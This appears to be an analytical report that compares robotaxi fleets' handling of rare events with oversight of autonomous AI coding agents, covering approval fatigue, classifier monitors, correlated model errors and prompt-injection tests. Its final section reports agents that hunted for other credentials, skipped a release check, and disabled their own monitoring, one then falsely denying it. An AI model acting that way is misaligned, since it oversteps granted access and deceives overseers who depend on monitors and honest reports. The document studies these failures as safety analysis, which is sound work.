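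What happens as a fleet grows depends on how rare the rare kinds are. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i², so that the tenth kind is a hundred times rarer than the first. After n odd events, the fleet will probably have met the kinds up to roughly i = √n, since each of those is expected to occur at least once. The combined frequency of the remaining kinds is roughly proportional to 1/√n. A more exact calculation puts the chance that the next odd event is of a new kind at about 0.69/√n.

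Ten times as much experience therefore cuts the rate of new kinds of situation per mile by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. But a fleet that also drives ten times as many miles a year meets about 3.2 times as many new kinds each year (10/√10). The table assumes that the number of odd events per mile stays the same and uses the rate at the start of the year.

| Odd events met so far | Chance that the next is a new kind | Odd events a year | New kinds a year |
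|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 10,000 | about 70 |
| 100,000 | 0.22% | 100,000 | about 220 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 1,000,000 | about 690 |

From the first row to the last, the rate of surprises per mile improves by a factor of ten, which is what an engineer would look at, but a city official who has to deal with each surprise sees ten times as many. That increase doesn't have to mean the company has become more careless.

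The result depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody outside the companies has the data to estimate. If frequencies fall more slowly, as 1/i^1.5, a tenfold increase in driving and experience raises new kinds per year by a factor of 4.6. If they fall faster, as 1/i³, the factor is 2.2. If there were only 1,000 kinds in total, all equally common, a fleet would almost certainly meet every one within 10,000 events, and no new kinds would remain. The calculation therefore shows that surprises can increase with fleet size even while every car gets better, but not that they must.

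All of these versions assume that each new mile is drawn from the same mix of events. Robotaxi companies change that mix when they enter new cities or begin using freeways. Other people change it by building new kinds of vehicle or putting fireworks in front of cars. Fleet growth changes it too, because a jam of 50 robotaxis can't occur in a fleet of 20, however many miles those 20 drive.

An operator can also reduce the number of unseen kinds of situation without more driving, by learning from people with longer records of what happens on the roads. Matthew Raifman, a driverless-car policy researcher at Berkeley, told the Times that some events are "edge cases for autonomous vehicles, but not necessarily edge cases for transportation". Large crowds at a marathon or festival, for example, are normal in a big city. Emergency managers and highway patrol officers could probably list many situations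 that a robotaxi fleet has not yet logged.

A fleet can keep failing at a kind of event it has already encountered. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the fall, after corrections in the spring and summer. A fleet's failures in any year include known kinds that haven't been fully fixed as well as new kinds, and the Good-Turing estimate covers only the new ones.

### Whether failures have become rarer

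Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars in August 2026, up from about 700 early in 2025. The Times reported that the company had issued three federal recalls since December, compared with three in the previous 22 months. If we count the later period as eight months, recalls became about 2.8 times as frequent while the fleet grew more than fivefold. Waymo issued two more recalls in November.

These figures are weak evidence that failures per car have fallen. Six recalls are too few to establish a trend, and a recall is a legal filing that can cover one incident or dozens. Waymo calls its recent recalls proactive, and a company that files more readily will have more recalls without its cars driving any worse. The November recall over closed freeway lanes concerned much the same problem as the earlier recall over construction zones, so it wasn't a newly discovered kind of failure.

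Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp told the Times that the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* quotes an expert who expects that "the more they scale, the more edge cases they'll find". Both can be true, because the total number of edge cases can rise while the rate falls. If driving grows fivefold, the rate has to fall by more than 80 percent for the total to fall.

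A similar confusion affects the CNN investigation that Maxwell summarizes. CNN found records of hundreds of incidents, and Waymo replied that they were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. A rider deciding whether to order a car should care mainly about the fraction, but the total affects the workload of the police officers whom San Francisco says it frequently has to send to stalled robotaxis. Waymo also told CNN that it had more than halved the emergency calls it makes about passengers. This is an improvement for responders but little evidence of how the cars drive.

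The most direct evidence would be the number of stoppages per mile over several years. California collects the stoppage data, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly figures. Outsiders do have much of the data on how much the cars drive. Hubbard reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a monthly record for the state. Without the number of stoppages, the ride count measures the cars' exposure to trouble but not how they handled it.

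Published figures would need careful interpretation. Nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California now carry no passenger, according to Hubbard, and an empty car can block a junction just as a full one can. If empty driving grew faster than rides, stoppages per ride could rise while stoppages per mile stayed flat. Mass events would also distort the trend. In a hypothetical ordinary quarter with 5,000 stoppage events, adding the 1,593 from one evening in December would raise the total by 32 percent. An operator could publish the rate both with and without such evenings, because the full rate describes what the public experienced, while the rate that excludes them better measures the cars' everyday performance.

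### Methods meant to handle unseen situations

Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, told the Times that the goal is to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before". He said that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next without retraining. Waymo's expansion to 15 metropolitan areas is some evidence of this kind of generalization, but a new city mostly contains familiar things in new places. Handling a new kind of event is harder, and researchers are working on it in several ways.

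One way to train and test software on rare scenes is to generate them in simulation. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a "world model", a neural network that produces realistic camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have seldom or never recorded. It builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind, and engineers can control the scene with text. Waymo's examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street. A simulator can produce thousands of variations of an event that occurs once in ten million miles.

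Waymo's announcement showed what the simulator could generate but did not measure how much training on such scenes reduces errors on public roads. Two months after the announcement, the San Antonio car detected the flood but kept going. A simulator can help with such an error only if it models what deep water does to a car and engineers reward the right response. A person or an automated search also has to identify the scene to simulate. Simulating one car at a dark junction would not have revealed the December backlog, because engineers would have needed to simulate the fleet and its remote agents together.

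Another approach uses models that reason in language before they choose a path. A model trained on large amounts of text and images might predict that a horse could bolt, even if it has no driving examples with horses. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that links a written explanation of the scene to a planned path. On difficult cases, its plans were up to 12 percent more accurate than those of a version that produced only paths. Nvidia also drove it on city streets, where it produced a plan in 99 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time driving.

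The 12 percent came from comparing planned paths with recorded driving, not from counting failures on the road. The road test showed that the model could run in a car, but a short test can't show how it handles events that occur once in a million miles. The car's actions also may not match the model's written explanation, so Nvidia trained the model to make the two more consistent.

Researchers also need to compare such models on rare events, but most driving datasets consist largely of ordinary traffic. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), the part of its Open Dataset for end-to-end driving, contains 4,021 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of ordinary driving. The situations include construction zones, objects in the road and unusual vehicles. Models receive images from eight cameras and predict where the car should go next.

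The usual score for a prediction is its distance from the path the recorded car took. That penalizes a model for passing a fallen branch on the left if the recorded car passed it on the right, even if both were safe. For this dataset, people instead rated several possible paths from 0 to 10, and a model's score depends on how closely its prediction matches a highly rated one. Poutine, a model with 3 billion parameters that won Waymo's 2025 contest, scored 7.99 on the test recordings. On a separate set of recordings, an earlier version scored nearly as high as the paths the recorded cars had taken.

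This is good evidence that a fairly small model can choose sensible paths in rare scenes. But the models never controlled a car. A bad prediction in these tests doesn't affect the next image, while a small error on a road can put the car in a position that makes the next decision harder. The score is also an average, so it can hide a dangerous error in a single scene.

The benchmark measures performance on rare events more than on new ones, because the training recordings come from the same broad categories as the test recordings. A stricter test would remove an entire category, such as floods, from all the driving data used in training and then measure how the model handles that category. Repeating this for each category would estimate performance on the next unseen category, by the same reasoning used in the Good-Turing example, where events are removed from the log one at a time. The test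 would still miss situations that nobody has recorded. An operator could partly make up for this by testing each new software version on incidents that occurred after its training data ended, and publishing how many it would have handled correctly before engineers wrote a fix.

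## What the robotaxi record suggests for other autonomous AI agents

Companies also run autonomous software agents that write code, operate computers and handle business processes such as refunds. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. Software engineering made up almost half of the actions in a sample of Anthropic's customer traffic, so most of the direct evidence concerns coding agents.

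Four lessons from robotaxis seem relevant to other autonomous AI agents: stopping can cause problems, people can review only a limited number of requests for approval, copies of one model share weaknesses, and success rates that include unreported human help overstate autonomy. Studies of software agents were not designed to test these lessons, so the comparisons with cars are this report's inferences.

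### Halting halfway through a database migration

The Waymo car that stopped partway through a U-turn in Austin blocked more of the street than if it had never begun the turn. Stopping partway through a software task can also leave things worse than not starting. Suppose an online shop stores its 10 million customer addresses in a single database column and wants separate columns for street, city and postal code. An agent makes this change, called a migration, in four steps. It adds the new columns, copies the addresses into them in batches, switches the shop's ten servers to the new columns one at a time, and deletes the old column. At some point it meets something unexpected and stops to ask a person.

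| Where the agent halts | State of the system | Effect on the shop | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding columns | Some new columns, all empty | None | Delete them |
| Copying | 6 of 10 million addresses copied | None at first, but the copies go out of date | Delete the copies and start again |
| Switching servers | 4 of 10 servers use the new columns | Servers disagree about addresses | Switch back and merge recent changes |
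| After deleting the old column | Only the new columns remain | None, if the copies are right | Restore a backup |

If the agent halts during the copying, the copies can go out of date, although this does no immediate harm because every server still uses the old column. Suppose 500 customers an hour change their address, and about 300 of those changes affect addresses the agent has already copied. If nobody answers the agent's question over a 60-hour weekend, about 18,000 copies will be wrong by Monday. Resuming with the next batch would leave them wrong, so restarting can be harder than stopping here too.

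Halting while switching the servers is worse, because a customer can change an address through one server and then get the old address from another. If the remaining six servers take a minute to switch, the agent should probably finish and then ask, unless it has found a fault in the new columns. Stopping does little harm during the copying but a lot a few minutes later, so a fixed rule to stop whenever uncertain can't suit both steps.

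Databases offer some protection through transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent's program crashes during a transaction, the database cancels the unfinished changes. But if the agent leaves the transaction open while it waits for an answer, the rows it has changed usually stay locked, and other programs that need to change them have to wait. This is the closest software equivalent of a car waiting in a traffic lane for a confirmation check.

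The comparison fails mainly because software can often return to an earlier state, which engineers call a rollback. After a failed copy, the shop can delete the new columns and lose only some time, but a car in the middle of a junction can't undo having entered it.

A rollback restores only the database, though. If the agent has emailed customers about their new addresses, restoring the table won't recall the emails. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. If such actions were spread evenly, a job of 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many long jobs will have none. The 0.8 percent estimate is rough, because Claude classified the actions from limited context.

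There is little direct evidence on agents that halt midway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted migrations on a live production database among past incidents with its coding agent, but there the agent erred by starting the migrations rather than by halting partway through.

In auto mode, a separate classifier model checks riskier actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to a person, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended. Ending the process doesn't undo completed steps, so the shop's servers could remain split between the two formats.

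False alarms are much less disruptive when an agent can try another way than they are on the road, where a needless stop delays the car and everyone behind it. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless ones. At that rate, a job of 1,000 actions would have about four needless blocks, each usually requiring one retry.

In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, a LessWrong post, hadad (2026) argues that an agent that refuses a task should simply stop and tell the user. The post criticizes agents that lock users out of their own systems or write notes to keep other agents from finishing the work. The advice is sound when an agent refuses at the start of a task, but stopping in the middle of a migration can also do damage, so the agent may need to reach a safe state first. Engineers can choose such states beforehand, for example by requiring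 the agent to ask all its questions before it switches the first server.

### Approval without reading

In the San Francisco blackout, robotaxis requested more approvals than people could give, and the queue of waiting cars made the shortage visible. People supervising software agents can run out of attention and still keep approving requests, so the work continues and nobody notices the shortage.

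For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless.

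An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is more informative. It had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Working in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk may have made the testers less careful than usual, while knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Neither effect easily explains why they caught fewer commands as sessions went on, though testers with very long sessions may have differed from the others.

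A developer who spent 20 seconds reading each request carefully would need 33 minutes for 100 requests, and five and a half hours if ten agents each made that many. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article, that human oversight becomes "the bottleneck" when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

Many users have stopped reviewing individual actions. In Anthropic's earlier usage data, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of uninterrupted work by the agent.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of approving each step, which is plausible. An interruption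 prevents harm only if it comes before the harmful action, though, and the longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

A system could also ask fewer, broader questions, such as whether to approve a whole plan instead of each action. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of its requests for single actions, so they clearly give plans more thought. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

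Asking fewer questions works only if the model can judge when to ask. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. As with a car's novelty detector, a proper test would measure both how often the agent asks when it should and how often it asks when it needn't. Anthropic's data measure how often the agent asks, but not whether it should have.

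Anthropic has responded by letting the classifier decide most approvals. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that this is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that the other 11 percent would still get through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

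A remote worker usually gives a robotaxi a fact about the street, which better software might eventually supply, whereas a user who approves an agent's action tells it what they want. In a separate test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Asking the user could have prevented those errors, provided the user read the question.

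Most coding agents also have their own user, so one agent's question doesn't delay another's. A company that runs hundreds of unattended agents with one small support team is more like Waymo. If a bank changed the format of its payment records overnight, every agent that processed them might need help in the same hour.

### Mistakes that models share

Like robotaxis in a fleet, copies of a software agent can all fail from the same cause. A single input can trigger such a failure more easily in software agents, because a thousand of them can read the same web page within a minute.

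Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If each model picked at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. Two closely related Meta models matched 97 percent of the time. Models from the same developer tended to agree more. More accurate models did too, so the overlap may not disappear as models improve.

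A company gains less from having several models vote if the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3 percent, even though at least one of them had the right answer on 98.4 percent. Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models share mistakes, because they offer only a few wrong answers and often make one of them tempting.

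Shared blind spots can also be very narrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 136 simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture. Each task came in four closely related versions, and each model attempted every version six times. In one spatial reasoning task, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions produced only 11 wrong answers in total, so a tester who tried just one of those would probably have noticed little wrong. The researchers kept only tasks that earlier models had failed, so the results show that such blind spots exist but not how common they are in ordinary work.

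A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows what shared mistakes do to a second check. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 1 percent of false claims get past both. If the second model is a copy that makes the same errors, 10 percent get past both, and the second check adds nothing.

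Gorbett and colleagues found intermediate correlations when they read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activity. In one version of the test, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model is wrong 10 percent of the time, the formula gives a 4.2 percent chance that two models from the same family are both wrong, and a 3.3 percent chance for two models from different families.

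Using a second model from a different family therefore helps little. The models' actual error rates varied, but two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for two models from different families. In another version of the test, mixing families made the result slightly worse. The second model's accuracy mattered more than its developer. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli's finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

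A person and a classifier can also miss the same dangerous commands. The totals from Anthropic's tester experiment imply that people refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier blocked (15 percent), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5 percent). Six cases are too few for a precise rate, but people seem to have been worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the number of dangerous commands allowed from 116 to 110.

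One advantage of language models over rigid programs is that they don't always repeat a mistake. On average, about half of the shortfall in consistency that Kelly and colleagues measured came from questions a model sometimes answered correctly. Running the model twice can expose these errors when the answers differ. It doesn't help with the other half, where the model was wrong on all six attempts.

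Attackers make shared blind spots more dangerous for software agents. The man who put a firework in front of a Waymo car on July 4 could affect only the cars that passed, but someone who finds a web page that misleads one agent can use it against every copy. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the testing company Trajectory Labs developed prompt-injection attacks against an older Claude model and then tried them on newer models. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. The results are encouraging for auto mode, but they also show that an attack designed for one developer's model can sometimes work on another's.

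### Success with a person's help

Success rates for software agents can hide human help, as Waymo's ride totals do. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks, but a person corrects it during 40 of them. Its success rate without help could be from 50 to 90 percent, depending on how many of the corrections were necessary.

Anthropic has published more about the human help its coding agent receives than the robotaxi companies have about the help their cars receive. Between August and December 2025, its staff's interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per Claude Code session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is good evidence that the agent became more useful and needed less help. But people still intervened often enough that a success in December may have been partly their work.

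Among Anthropic's customers, 73 percent of agents' actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex. The true figures may be higher, because customers can review an agent's work where Anthropic can't observe it. None of these figures measures how often a person changed the outcome, and that figure is missing for robotaxis too.

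Counting interventions is a less reliable way to measure inability in software agents than in cars. A robotaxi's task is usually clear once the passenger has entered a destination, but people often figure out what they want from a software agent while it is working. About 32 percent of users' interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 5 percent, the user changed the requirements, which doesn't mean the agent had failed.

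People also help when they run an agent several times and keep the best result. Kelly and colleagues measured how much difference this can make. To pass their strictest score, a model must be right on all 16 attempts at a task, four at each of its four versions, while the most lenient score requires only one right answer in 16.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
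|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 85.8 percent on the strictest score. A user who retries until the answer is right may think the model is nearly perfect, but a company that runs the same model unattended every night should care more about the last column.

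The scores would fall even further if every attempt failed independently. A model that is right 97.8 percent of the time would then be right 16 times in a row only about 70 percent of the time, but GPT-6.2 Astra managed 92.4 percent because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. This makes it more dependable on most tasks, but trying again is less likely to help on the few it gets wrong.

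These figures come from models that answered single questions without tools, and earlier models had found those questions difficult, so the figures are not failure rates for agents. An agent can sometimes notice and fix its own mistake, for example when a test of its code fails. But one misreading early in a long job can also spoil every step that follows.

Some evaluations involve no hidden human help. Anthropic notes that a well-known test by the research organization METR measures what models can do without human interaction or real-world consequences, and argues that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. Developers of software agents can run tests like METR's on copies of real systems, where a failure harms nobody. Testing a robotaxi without remote help would require public roads or a simulation of them.

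### Agents that press on instead of stalling

A robotaxi has a bounded domain, and its engineers have given it a fallback for when it can't continue. An agent with an open-ended task, such as getting a program to work, may have neither. Nobody has listed all the conditions in which it may operate, and it can often try many more things than a car can. When one approach fails, it may try another in a situation where a car would stall.

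In one example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials without asking. In another, an agent's software release failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Counting only halted tasks would have missed both incidents, just as counting stalls misses cars that drive into closed freeway lanes.

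OpenAI described a more troubling form of this in October 2026. In two cases, its agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe.

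Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so their error was in deciding what to do. The Waymo car that detected floodwater in San Antonio and drove on made the same kind of error. Two cases can't show how often agents make it, and the false denial has no obvious counterpart among robotaxis.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, favors stalling. It requires Microsoft's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). It also bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft intends the code to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so it is too early to know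 whether it changes how models behave.

The robotaxi record suggests that such a rule is sensible but incomplete. An agent that fails halfway through switching the shop's servers has obeyed the rule but still left customers with conflicting addresses, so developers also need to specify the state in which a failed task should end. The rule also depends on the model recognizing when it is using a workaround. OpenAI's agents had interpreted their instructions as permission, and a model that makes this mistake may not realize it is breaking a rule.

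Restricting what an agent can access depends less on the agent's judgment. Waymo found it easier to keep its cars off freeways than to make them recognize every closed lane. Likewise, an agent without write access to a production database can't leave a migration half finished. Willison favors this approach for coding agents and looks for ways to run them without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The restriction makes the agent less useful, because a person has to carry out the migration, just as Waymo's passengers now have to take slower streets.
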